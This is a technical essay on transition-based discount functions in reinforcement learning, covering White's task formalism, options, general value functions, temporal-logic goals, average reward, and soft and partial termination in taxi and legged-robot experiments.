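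Huang makes a good case for the state-based form in ordinary episodic tasks. He treats a terminal state as a normal state, where the agent spends one step and receives a reward, such as the reward for a win or a loss. In a board game, for example, the terminal state is the final position, which the player actually sees. Any action in a terminal state leads to the first state of a new episode. The discount is 0 in terminal states and 1 elsewhere. Huang acknowledges that this is closer to an idea White argues against than to her own. It still produces a single endless stream of experience without an absorbing state, and he proves that every policy has a unique stationary distribution in it.

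The transition form isn't the only way to unify episodic and continuing tasks, but I'd still make it the default. It includes the state-based form as a special case, so a designer who only needs $\gamma(s')$ can write that.

### The practical costs

White calls the transition form "strictly more desirable" because adding states has drawbacks. The first is the number of states added, and the others depend less on the worst case.

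A learner that approximates values usually describes each state by a list of numbers, its features, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them. The hypothetical states need features too. If $s_4$ had its own, the learner would use some of its limited capacity on a state that doesn't exist, and its estimates for real states could get worse. White solves this by giving each hypothetical state the features of the state that follows it. The estimates for $s_4$ and $s_1$ are then identical, so a one-step learner that compares them finds no error and changes nothing.

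Eligibility traces complicate this. A trace fades by a factor $\lambda$ on each step, and the full construction turns every transition into two steps. A learner with $\lambda = 0.9$ would therefore converge to the solution that $\lambda = 0.81$ gives in the original environment. A designer who notices this can correct for it.

Suppose two learners share one stream of experience. One predicts the number of steps to the goal in the chain, and the other predicts the number of steps until the agent next falls back from $s_2$ to $s_1$. The first needs a hypothetical state between $s_3$ and $s_1$, and the second needs one between $s_2$ and $s_1$, so they no longer share an environment. Both could use an environment with all five states if each applied a discount of 1 in the other's hypothetical state. A third learner with a constant discount of 0.9 would also have to use 1 in both hypothetical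 states, or it would discount those transitions twice and get 0.81. Adding a prediction can therefore require changes to the discounts of existing ones.

With transition-based discounts, each of the three learners has its own discount function on the same three states, and adding another learner doesn't affect the others. This seems to me the strongest of White's practical arguments, because it holds even when state-based discounts would require only one extra state per learner. It doesn't apply to learners whose predictions all end in states the environment already has, because they can share an environment under state-based discounts too.

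**Changed distributions.** In the repaired chain, the 75% policy spends 27/163 of its steps, or about 17%, in $s_4$. The shares of $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are 52/163, 48/163 and 36/163, which are in the right proportions. But $s_4$ has the same value and features as $s_1$, so an average error over all steps would count $s_1$ as if its share were 79/163. Setting the interest in $s_4$ to 0 fixes this but adds one more special case.

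Researchers often report results by the number of episodes for episodic tasks and by the number of steps for continuing tasks. White recommends using steps for both. She also criticizes the usual cap on episode length because, if it is too low, it can penalize an algorithm that takes a long time to reach the goal in its first few episodes but then learns faster than other algorithms. A limit on the total number of steps avoids this, since an algorithm can use them for a few long episodes or many short ones.

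Huang's version also has a single stream of steps, so this advice doesn't depend on transition-based discounts. But hypothetical states distort the count. In 1,200 real steps of the chain, an agent that always goes right finishes 400 episodes, and the 75% policy finishes about 238. If each ending takes an extra step out of the 1,200, the numbers fall to 300 and about 199. The better agent's lead shrinks from 68% to 51% because it finishes episodes more often and so takes the extra step more often.

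## Which kinds of task the discount function can express

Episodic tasks need a discount of 0 on each transition that ends an episode, and discounted continuing tasks need a constant discount below 1. White's definition also covers options and general value functions, which researchers had defined separately. Some other goals fit only if we add memory to the state, and a few don't fit at all.

### Options

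Proposition 1 in White's paper turns an option with policy $\pi$, starting states $\mathcal{I}$ and stopping probabilities $\beta(s)$ into a task:

- $\mathcal{P}$ contains only $\pi$, and the rewards are those of the environment.
- $\gamma(s, a, s') = 1 - \beta(s')$.
- $i(s) = 1$ for states in $\mathcal{I}$ and 0 for all others.

The proof is little more than these definitions. As in *Horde*, the discount is the probability of not stopping. If future rewards also have a constant discount of 0.9, the discount becomes $0.9\,(1 - \beta(s'))$. White adds that if we optimize the option's policy with this interest, we should start the policy only from $\mathcal{I}$, because it will have learned poorly elsewhere.

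The task format is slightly more general than the original definition of an option. An option can now stop on a particular transition, such as going through a door in one direction, and the interest can take values other than 0 and 1.

This task measures only what the option collects while it runs, and an agent that plans with options needs more than that. Sutton and Barto give the model of an option $\omega$ two parts. If $\tau$ is the number of steps the option lasts and $\gamma$ is the constant discount, they are

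$$r(s, \omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{\tau-1} R_\tau\right]$$
$$p(s' \mid s, \omega) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Pr(\omega \text{ stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})$$

The value of choosing option $\omega$ in state $s$ is then $r(s, \omega) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \omega)\, v(s')$, where $v(s')$ is the value of continuing from the state $s'$ where the option stopped.

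Suppose a robot can walk to a near door in one step or to a far door in three, with a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$. The value from the near door onwards is 2, and from the far door it is 10.

| Option | Reward while running | Discount at the end | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | −1 | 0.9 | −1 + 0.9 · 2 = 0.8 |
| Far door | −2.71 | 0.729 | −2.71 + 0.729 · 10 = 4.58 |

The near door is better if we count only the rewards collected on the way, but a planner should choose the far door.

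We can also write the end-state part of the model as tasks, with one task for each state $x$ where the option may stop. Each task uses the option's policy, a discount of $\gamma(1-\beta(s'))$, and a reward of $\gamma\beta(x)$ on arrival in $x$ and 0 otherwise. For the far door this gives 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.729, as in the table. Sutton and Barto use the same construction but leave the factor $\gamma$ out of the reward, which would give 0.81. An option with ten possible end states needs eleven tasks for its model. None of the tasks includes the value $v(s')$, because it depends on what the agent does after the option stops.

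That value also matters when the agent improves the option's own policy, since a good policy may accept a longer walk to finish somewhere useful. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, handle this with an exit reward. Their learning target for an option is

$$R + \gamma\left[(1-\beta(s'))\,V(s') + \beta(s')\,U(s')\right]$$

where $V$ is the option's value and $U(s')$ is the value of being free to choose again in $s'$. Proposition 1 corresponds to $U = 0$. We could move the term $\gamma\beta(s')U(s')$ into the reward function and get a task in White's format again, but the reward would then change each time the agent revised its estimate of $U$.

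Liu and Jing also distinguish when a subtask ends from when the agent may choose a new one. In their grid example with a reward of −1 per step, an agent that learns to run every subtask to its end gets a return of −12. If it keeps the same policy but may choose again on every step, it gets −11. If it may also choose again on every step while learning, it gets −8. Rewards stop counting toward a subtask under the same conditions in all three cases. A discount function specifies those conditions, but not when the agent may switch subtasks.

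### Predicting a collision

A general value function has the form of a value function but can add up any signal, which Sutton and Barto call the cumulant. In one of their examples, a vacuum-cleaning robot predicts whether its battery will run out before it reaches the charger, and a built-in reflex sends it back as soon as the prediction rises above zero. White's reward function can be any function of a transition, so we can use the cumulant as the reward without defining anything new.

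White's own example is a taxi in a grid that predicts whether it will hit a wall under a given policy. She sets $\gamma(s, a, s) = 0$ whenever the taxi tries to move and stays in the same state. To get a probability, we also need a reward of 1 on that transition and 0 on every other. Suppose the taxi has a 10% chance of hitting a wall on each step, wherever it is, and the discount is 0.95 on all transitions without an impact. Then

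$$v = 0.1 \cdot (1 + 0 \cdot v) + 0.9 \cdot (0 + 0.95\, v) = 0.1 + 0.855\, v$$

so $v = 0.1/0.145$, or about 0.69. If we read the discount of 0.95 as a 5% chance per step that we stop watching, this is the probability that the taxi hits a wall while we are still watching. With a discount of 1 in place of 0.95, the value would be 1, since the taxi is certain to hit a wall eventually.

The discount on impact must be 0 for the value to be a probability. If it were 0.95 there too, the equation would be $v = 0.1 + 0.95\,v$, which gives $v = 2$, the expected number of collisions with later ones counting less.

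This prediction depends on whether the state changes, which $s'$ alone doesn't show, because the taxi is in the same cell before and after it hits the wall. A discount of 0 on every cell next to a wall would end the prediction whenever the taxi drove up to one, even if it didn't hit it. The action matters as well, because trying to pick up a passenger who isn't there also leaves the state unchanged. If the state included the reading of a bump sensor, however, a state-based discount of 0 when the sensor is pressed would be enough.

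*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) applies the same form to machines that wear out. Each prediction has its own signal and discount on each transition, and the definition doesn't require actions. A machine with $K$ ways to fail has $1 + K$ predictions, one for its remaining life and one for the probability of each kind of failure.

Suppose a pump has a 2% chance of leaking and a 3% chance of seizing up on each step. We set the discount to 0 on any failure and to 1 on every other transition. A reward of 1 per step then makes the value the pump's expected remaining life, 1/0.05 = 20 steps. A reward of 1 only for a leak makes it the probability that the pump fails by leaking, 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. If the discount were 0 only for leaks, the prediction would continue past a seizure and could count a leak that happened after the repair.

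### Goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) adapts it to reinforcement learning because ordinary rewards can fail to express even a simple goal. In the paper's example, an agent should reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision. The agent can go *through* a bad state, which takes one step and always leads to the goal. It can also go *around*, which avoids bad states and reaches the goal with probability $1-p$, but leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever with probability $p$. Going around is the right choice whenever $p < 1$, since going through always violates the condition.

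With a constant discount of 0.8, a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty $r$ for each step into or within a bad state, the returns are

$$\text{through: } 0.8 - r \qquad\qquad \text{around: } 0.8\,(1-p) - 5pr$$

The factor 5 is $1/(1-0.8)$, because the stuck agent receives the penalty at every step forever. At $p = 0.1$, going around is better if $r$ is above 0.16. At $p = 0.3$, going around is worse for every penalty, and raising the penalty widens the gap.

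Littman and colleagues solve this by adding memory to the state, so that the reward can depend on whether the agent has already been in a bad state. A varying discount solves this particular example without memory. We drop the penalty and set the discount to 0 on every transition into a bad state. Going through then has a return of 0 and going around has a return of $0.8\,(1-p)$, which is better for every $p$ below 1. Once the agent enters a bad state, the product of the discounts stays at 0, so later rewards add nothing to the return and the state doesn't need to record the failure.

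In their language, each operator expires with a fixed probability on every step, which we can call $\mu$. "Eventually $p$" then means that $p$ happens before the operator expires. If $p$ and $q$ are simple conditions that we can check on each transition, a formula with one operator translates directly into a reward and a discount:

| Formula | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually $p$ | 1 when $p$ happens, otherwise 0 | 0 when $p$ happens, otherwise $1-\mu$ |
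| Always $q$ | $\mu$ while $q$ holds, otherwise 0 | 0 when $q$ fails, otherwise $1-\mu$ |
| $q$ until $p$ | 1 when $p$ happens, otherwise 0 | 0 when $p$ happens or $q$ fails, otherwise $1-\mu$ |

The value is the probability that the formula holds. The taxi's wall prediction is an "eventually" formula with $\mu = 0.05$.

The random expiry makes these goals learnable. Suppose one action keeps the agent safe with certainty and another fails once in a million steps. Without expiry, the probability of staying safe forever is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and no fixed number of trials is enough to tell such actions apart in general. With $\mu = 0.1$, the probabilities of staying safe until expiry are 1 and about 0.99999, so choosing the wrong action makes almost no difference.

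A discount function alone can't express a goal with stages unless the state shows which stages the agent has completed. Littman and colleagues give the example of reaching a red cell without touching a blue one and then going to a green cell. The agent should be rewarded at green only if it has already been to red, but its position doesn't show whether it has. Adding the memory needed to track this goal to their 25-cell grid gives 98 states. In one of their grids, the agent walks around a blue barrier to reach red and then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue no longer applies. The taxi task involves a similar sequence but needs no extra memory because its state already includes the passenger's location.

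The added memory weakens White's separation of task and environment, because it is specific to one goal but has to be part of the state. This causes the same problem for learners with different goals as hypothetical states do.

#### Goals that never end

Some goals in temporal logic require repeating something forever, such as returning to a charger. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discounts for these goals. The method translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress towards the goal, and combines its states with those of the environment. The agent then has to visit certain "accepting" states infinitely often. On leaving an accepting state, it gets a reward of $1-\gamma_B$ and a discount of $\gamma_B$. On all other transitions, the reward is 0 and the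 discount is $\gamma$, which is closer to 1.

If $\gamma$ were exactly 1, a run that keeps visiting accepting states would have a return of

$$(1-\gamma_B)(1 + \gamma_B + \gamma_B^2 + \cdots) = 1$$

A run with only $b$ visits would have a return of $1-\gamma_B^b$, which approaches 0 as $\gamma_B$ approaches 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of a state approaches the probability of satisfying the formula if both discounts approach 1, with $\gamma$ doing so fast enough that $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ approaches 0.

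If an agent visits an accepting state every ten steps, the formula certainly holds and the value should be 1. With $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and a start in an accepting state, the value is about 0.10 if $\gamma$ is also 0.99, 0.92 if $\gamma$ is 0.9999, and 0.99 if $\gamma$ is 0.99999. Using 0.99 for both discounts therefore badly underestimates the probability that the formula holds. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) notes that both discounts have to be as close to 1 as possible to reduce the error.

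Several later papers set $\gamma$ to exactly 1, which can also give the Bellman equation more than one solution. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that chooses between two states and can never leave the one it chooses. One state is accepting and has a value of 1. The other gives no reward and has a discount of 1, so its equation is $V = V$, which every number solves. A learner that settled on 2 for this state would wrongly prefer it to the accepting one. They prove that the equation has only the correct solution if the value is fixed at 0 in every closed group of states without an accepting one.

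*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also defines a discount function on the combined states and proves that maximizing the discounted reward maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Guarantees for continuous states and actions remain an open problem.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) finds the meaning of nested operators in Littman and colleagues' language unclear. It studies a logic that scores each run directly, so "eventually $p$" is worth $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first becomes true after $n$ steps. The score for two goals together is the smaller of their scores. Suppose an agent should keep $p$ true as long as possible but also make it false as soon as possible. If it waits $k$ steps, its score is the smaller of $1-\lambda^k$ and $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the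 best choice is to wait 69 steps, so the agent has to count steps.

Alur and colleagues prove that if all operators share one discount, the best policy needs only finite memory, and a finite machine can generate rewards that express the formula. If the operators have different discounts, the best policy may need infinite memory.

### Average reward

In many continuing tasks, the natural goal is the highest average reward per step. For a constant discount, there is a close link between this goal and the discounted return. Let $d(s)$ again be the long-run share of steps in $s$, and weight the values of the states by these shares:

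$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d(s)\, v_\pi(s)$$

Now we replace each value with the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward and $P_\pi(s, s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy, this gives

$$J(\pi) = \bar r + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left( \sum_s d(s)\, P_\pi(s, s') \right) v_\pi(s')$$

The sum in brackets is the flow into $s'$, which equals $d(s')$. Therefore $J(\pi) = \bar r + \gamma J(\pi)$, and

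$$J(\pi) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}$$

The discount only rescales the average reward, so it can't change which policy is best. Sutton and Barto give this argument under the heading "The Futility of Discounting in Continuing Problems".

This seems to conflict with the textbook exercise in which going left gives rewards of 1 and 0, going right gives 0 and 2, and left is better at $\gamma = 0$. The exercise compares values only in the starting state, where they are 1 for left and 0 for right. Including the state halfway round each loop gives averages of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5$ for left and $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 2) = 1$ for right, so right is better even at $\gamma = 0$. An ordinary learning agent would still go left, because it chooses by comparing actions in its current state. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) notes more generally that common algorithms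 such as Q-learning find different policies for different discounts and don't maximize the average reward.

With varying discounts, even the weighted objective $J$ can disagree with the average reward. The discount now has to stay inside the sum:

$$J(\pi) = \bar r + \sum_s d(s) \sum_{s'} P_{\pi,\gamma}(s, s')\, v_\pi(s')$$

Here $P_{\pi,\gamma}(s, s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ with each transition's probability multiplied by its discount. The flows no longer add up to $d(s')$, so the last step of the derivation fails.

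Suppose an agent can repeat an upper loop or a lower loop, each with a step out and a step back. The upper loop gives a reward of 1 on the step out and 1.5 on the step back, and the lower loop gives 2 and 0. In both loops, the discount is 0 on the step out and 0.9 on the step back.

| | Upper loop | Lower loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25 | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 |
| Value at the start | 1 | 2 |
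| Value at the halfway point | 1.5 + 0.9 · 1 = 2.4 | 0 + 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 |
| $J$, the mean of the two values | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The upper loop has the higher average reward, but the lower one scores higher on the discounted objective. The reward on the way out has a weight of 1 in the return that starts there and 0.9 in the return that starts one step earlier, for a total of 1.9. The reward on the way back has a total weight of only 1, because the discount of 0 excludes it from all earlier returns. With a constant discount, all rewards would have the same total weight.

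White points this out to counter the common view that discounts are useful for predictions but the real aim of control is average reward. A designer who varies the discount is choosing a different goal. Adding zero discounts to a continuing task to create subtasks can therefore lower the agent's average reward.

Average reward doesn't fit White's definition exactly. The usual method subtracts the average reward from each reward and adds up the differences without a discount. In White's format, this would require a discount of 1 everywhere and a reward of $r(s, a, s') - \bar r$. But $\bar r$ depends on the policy, while a task's reward function must be the same for every policy in $\mathcal{P}$. Many algorithms instead use a constant discount close to 1. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), this works particularly well when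 the best action is clearly better than the others, but it may fail when the gap shrinks over long planning horizons.

### Tasks that need more than a discount function

**Fixed horizons.** If a task lasts exactly 50 steps, the discount should be 1 on the first 49 transitions and 0 on the last. The same transition could be the third or the fiftieth, so $\gamma(s, a, s')$ can't have a different value in each case unless the state includes the time. With 100 states, adding a step counter gives up to 5,000. A constant discount of 0.98 needs no counter and corresponds to a random length with a mean of 50 steps, but about 13% of runs would last more than 100 steps. The counter is needed only when the horizon is part of the task, not when a programmer sets a time limit just to cut runs short.

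Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward after a delay of $t$ steps a weight of $1/(1+t)$, so the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The discount at each step is the ratio of one weight to the previous one, which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the discount on a transition depends on when the return started. If the state includes a clock, transition-based discounts can give the right weights for the return from the start of the run, but not for returns that start later. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 5 at time 10 or 8 at time 12. At time 0, these are worth 5/11 (about 0.45) and 8/13 (about 0.62), so it plans to wait. At time 10, a hyperbolic agent would compare 5 with 8/3 and take the 5, but the agent with the clock would compare 5 with 8 · 11/13 (about 6.8) and still wait.

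For a fixed policy, we can also approximate the hyperbolic values by averaging the values from many learners, each with a different constant discount. This works because the weight $1/(1+t)$ is the average of $\gamma^t$ over all $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. It requires a separate task for each discount instead of a single task.

**Attitudes to risk.** Some risk-sensitive goals become expected sums if the state includes the total reward so far. For example, the manager of Ma and Yu's warehouse might want the best chance of a total of at least 9. We could then give a reward of 1 at the end if the total reaches 9 and 0 otherwise. The same approach works for the entropic risk measure, which ranks policies by the average of $e^{-\beta X}$ for a total reward $X$. It doesn't work for minimizing variance. The variance $\mathbb{E}[X^2] - (\mathbb{E}[X])^2$ contains the square of an average over all of a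 policy's runs, so no fixed reward for each transition can add up to the variance in expectation for every policy, even if the state includes the running total.

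## Soft termination and the taxi experiment

White uses the term "hard termination" for a discount of exactly 0 on a transition. Soft termination uses a small positive number ε instead, so that later rewards still count a little. White suggests it for cases where policies do equally well up to some transition but very differently after it. Hard termination gives such policies the same return, while soft termination favours the one that does better later.

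Suppose a robot has to fetch a tool and then carry it to a workbench. Route A has a reward of −3 up to the tool and −5 afterwards, and route B has −3.2 and then −4. If the discount is ε on the transition where the robot picks up the tool and 1 elsewhere, the returns are

$$\text{A: } -3 - 5\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{B: } -3.2 - 4\varepsilon$$

| ε | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
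| 0 | −3 | −3.2 | A |
| 0.1 | −3.5 | −3.6 | A |
| 0.2 | −4 | −4 | tie |
| 0.3 | −4.5 | −4.4 | B |
| 1 | −8 | −7.2 | B |

Route B earns 0.2 less reward before the tool and 1 more after it, so it is better once ε exceeds 0.2. In general, the threshold is the reward lost before the transition divided by the reward gained after it. A designer who sets ε to 0.1 therefore requires the gain after the subgoal to be more than ten times the loss before it.

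The correct discount is 1 if we want the lowest total cost and 0 if the robot's job ends when it has the tool. In the first case, any ε below 0.2 gives the wrong route. A discount between 0 and 1 is a compromise, and the main argument for it is that the agent can plan over shorter stretches. If each subgoal in a series has a discount of 0.1, the stretch after the next subgoal counts at 10% and the one after that at 1%.

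### The taxi

White tests soft termination on a five-by-five grid where a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four platforms and drops them off at another. Every step has a reward of −1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, which has 0. White adds the direction the taxi is facing to this standard test problem. A right turn reduces the reward by a further 0.05, a left turn by 0.1 and reversing by 0.2, and these penalties double with a passenger on board. The state consists of the taxi's position and direction, the passenger's location and the destination, which makes 2,000 combinations.

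The experiment compares four kinds of discount:

- **Soft termination:** 0.1 on a successful pickup and 0.99 on every other transition.
- **Hard termination:** 0 on a successful pickup.
- **State-based termination:** 0 on entering any state in which the taxi is at the pickup platform with the passenger on board.
- **Constant discounts:** eight values from 0.1 to 0.99.

In White's example trip, the taxi starts at (2,3) facing east, the passenger is at (4,4) and the destination is (3,0). With hard termination, the taxi drives two squares east and one north, making one turn before the pickup. It then needs two left turns with the passenger on board. With soft termination, it goes east, north and east again. This takes one more turn before the pickup, but the taxi arrives facing east and needs only two right turns afterwards. White reports a total reward of −7.7 with soft termination and −8 with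 hard termination. The taxi still delivers its passenger under hard termination because a new return starts right after the pickup.

The state-based taxi picks up the passenger, then drives one square away and back forever. Its return ends whenever it enters the platform with the passenger on board, so going back there yields a higher return than driving to the destination. Adding a hypothetical state for the pickup would fix this.

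White also ran each policy for 100 steps, repeated 5,000 times, and counted the completed trips and the cost of turning:

| Discount | Trips | Turning cost |
|---|---|---|
| Soft termination | 7.74 | 5.54 |
| Hard termination | 7.73 | 5.83 |
| State-based termination | 0.00 | 18.8 |
| Constant 0.1 | 0.00 | 2.48 |
| Constant 0.3 | 0.02 | 2.49 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.04 | 2.51 |
| Constant 0.6 | 0.03 | 2.49 |
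| Constant 0.7 | 7.12 | 4.52 |
| Constant 0.8 | 7.34 | 4.62 |
| Constant 0.9 | 3.52 | 4.57 |
| Constant 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.45 |

### How much the taxi experiment supports

The soft and hard versions complete the same number of trips, and the soft version incurs a 5% smaller penalty for turning. This is a small gain in one small domain, with a single ε that White chose by hand.

The hard-termination policy is optimal for the task as written, although White calls it suboptimal. The taxi's task is to reach the passenger with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty for turning is 0.1 on its route and 0.15 on the other. The policy looks worse only because White judges it by total reward, which is not the objective its discount function defines.

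By that measure, soft termination isn't clearly better either. Over 100 steps, the total reward is roughly −100, plus 2 for each completed trip, minus the penalty for turning. This gives −90.1 for soft termination, −90.4 for hard termination and −89.9 for a constant discount of 0.8. The constant discount completes fewer trips but loses less reward to turning. The differences are too small to rank the three confidently, but the table gives no reason to prefer soft termination to a well-chosen constant.

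The totals for the illustrated trip also don't match the stated costs. Both routes take eight moves, with turning costs of 0.35 and 0.5, so the totals should be −8.35 and −8.5. The reported totals of −7.7 and −8 fit if one move is free and every turn costs twice the stated amount, so the program may have used different costs from the paper. The choice of ε is harder to explain, because at ε = 0.1 the taxi should still have taken the hard-termination route. The soft route costs 0.05 more before the pickup and saves 0.2 after it, so the taxi should prefer it only when ε is above 0.25. Doubling every turning cost doesn't change this threshold. The direction the taxi faces after the drop-off could matter for the next trip, but by at most 0.2, which would lower the threshold only to about 0.125.

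White blames the failures of the constant discounts on "numerical imprecision". For the small discounts, there is a simpler but partial explanation. Suppose the taxi has just picked up its passenger and faces east. Delivering takes five moves and two right turns, and the drop-off's reward is 1 higher than an ordinary step's. With a constant discount γ, the discounted gain from the drop-off is $\gamma^5$ and the discounted penalty for the turns is $0.1 + 0.1\gamma^4$. At γ = 0.6 the gain is 0.078 and the penalty is 0.113, so the taxi does better to sit still with the passenger forever. At γ = 0.7 the gain is 0.168 and the penalty is 0.124, so the taxi does better to deliver. The number of trips in the table jumps between the same two values of γ. The explanation is only partial because a taxi that sat still would incur almost no turning penalty, and these taxis incurred about 2.5.

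At γ = 0.99, delivering is clearly worthwhile, so something went wrong in the calculation. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because the values are around −90 and computer arithmetic has about 16 significant digits. White computed the policies by repeated sweeps over the states. At this discount, an error shrinks by only 1% per sweep, so reducing an error of 90 to 0.05 takes about 750 sweeps. About 40 sweeps are enough when a discount of 0.1 applies once in every 13-step trip. White says only that the number of iterations was extensive, so the program may have stopped too early. If it did, the result would support White's suggestion that subgoals make good decisions easier to find, but more sweeps would also have fixed the problem.

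### Constraint violations as partial termination

A low discount raises the return in the taxi task, where nearly all rewards are negative, but lowers it when rewards are positive. *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses this second effect to keep a four-legged robot within its physical limits. Each violation of a limit reduces the current reward and all future ones by a fraction δ. In White's format, the reward becomes $(1-\delta)\,r$ and the discount becomes $\gamma(1-\delta)$. The robot keeps walking after a violation, since only the return is cut.

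The fraction depends on the worst violation at that moment:

$$\delta = \max_i \; p_i \cdot \min\left(\frac{c_i}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or 0 if the robot stays within the limit. $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i$ is the largest fraction that limit $i$ can take away.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.99, so its return is 100. A joint that should apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque applies 3.5. If the largest recent excess is 1 and $p_i$ is 0.25, then δ = 0.125 and the return falls to 87.5, a loss equal to 12.5 steps of reward. With a reward of −1 per step, the same violation would improve the return from −100 to −87.5 and the robot would learn to exceed its limits, which is why Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. A follow-up,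 *SoloParkour* (2024), adds a bonus of 0.5 to the reward on every step and raises any negative total to 0.

The discount function changes during training because $c_i^{\max}$ follows the robot's recent behaviour. For most limits, $p_i$ also rises from 0.05 to 0.25, so that the robot can explore early on. For collisions of the body or knees and for excessive force on the feet, $p_i$ stays at 1. In White's sense, the robot is therefore trained on a series of slightly different tasks.

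On flat ground in simulation, the method reached an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated method that adds penalties for violations to its training objective reached 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. When Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i$ to 1 for every limit, the reward was 0. They suggest that an untrained robot always violates some limit, so it never gets any reward to learn from. This is a stronger argument for partial termination than the taxi experiment, because hard termination prevented learning here.

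They also tested the real robot on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When they also made walking at the commanded speed a constraint, the success rate rose to 90.6%, but torque violations rose to 1.7%.

Chane-Sane and colleagues don't cite White and seem to have developed the idea independently. They start from the common practice of ending an episode when a robot falls, and from a 2022 method that cuts off all future reward at any violation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* had also used a discount that falls as costs accumulate, but its discount is an estimate of the real chance that someone will stop the agent, whereas the robot's designer invents that chance to shape its behaviour.

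### What partial termination leaves unpunished

Partial termination discourages violations without ruling them out. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which applies the method to a lunar robot, notes that the best policy will generally keep some violations if they bring enough extra reward. In the torque example, exceeding the limit is worthwhile if it adds more than 14.3 to the reward on that step, because $0.875 \cdot 114.3 \approx 100$. The formula also counts only the worst violation, so once one joint is over its limit, a second can go equally far over without further penalty.

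Using a single scale for each limit causes another problem. Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a simulated spacecraft to approach a piece of tumbling debris, grip it with two arms and stop its rotation. The largest violations of a limit set $c_i^{\max}$ for all phases, even if they happen in only one. If the approach produces excesses of 10, an excess of 0.5 during the grip has almost no effect, even though it matters a great deal there, since $p_i = 0.25$ gives a δ of only 0.0125. The method therefore splits the limit into a loose one that always applies and a tight one that applies only during contact, each with its own scale. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials, and a version with a single limit failed as predicted. The success rate doesn't measure the effect of the discount alone, because the method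 also changes the rewards and restricts the arms when the spacecraft is far from the debris.

The original formula reduces the discount only after a violation. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) starts reducing it at 70% of the limit and sets separate limits for a humanoid robot's upper and lower body. For an upper-body joint at 85% of its limit, δ is 0.375. In simulation, the upper body exceeded its limit on abrupt command changes 0.12% of the time, compared with 1.43% for the original method.

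Much of that improvement probably comes from the separate limits, because the original method had to use the looser lower-body limits for the whole body. In a related comparison, the average size of these changes fell from 1.63 to 0.83 with separate limits alone, and to 0.65 with the earlier reduction as well. Ordinary reward penalties did nearly as well in simulation, with violations 0.18% of the time and slightly better speed tracking. The difference was larger on the real robot, where the average change was 0.10, compared with 0.25 with penalties and 0.27 with the original method. When Panchal and colleagues lowered the starting point from 70% to 50%, training collapsed and upper-body violations rose to 4.02%. They don't cite White either.

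### A theory of partial termination

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two lines of work. They cite White for a discount that varies with the state and action, and Chane-Sane and colleagues for the use of termination. Each step has a continuation probability

$$\alpha(s,a) = e^{-\lambda \sum_i c_i(s,a)}$$

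The reward becomes $\alpha r$ and the discount becomes $\gamma\alpha$. This formula adds up all violations, so a second joint over its limit increases the penalty.

They also identify the constrained problem that such a discount solves, which is to maximize reward while keeping the probability of "survival" above some level. Survival means that the invented termination hasn't happened by a random time whose distribution depends on γ. Adding a constant η to every reward has the same effect as giving survival more weight. With a constant discount in a continuing task, this would change every policy's return by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect which policy is best. In the torque example, adding 1 to each reward doubles both the return, to 200, and the loss from the slip, to 25. The bonus in *SoloParkour* therefore also makes the robot more cautious.

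Many algorithms penalize a policy for differing from a reference policy, and it isn't obvious whether this penalty should stop at an invented termination or continue past it. Milosevic and colleagues derive an algorithm for each case. The one that continues the penalty was generally more stable, while the one that stops it sometimes earned more reward but varied more between runs.

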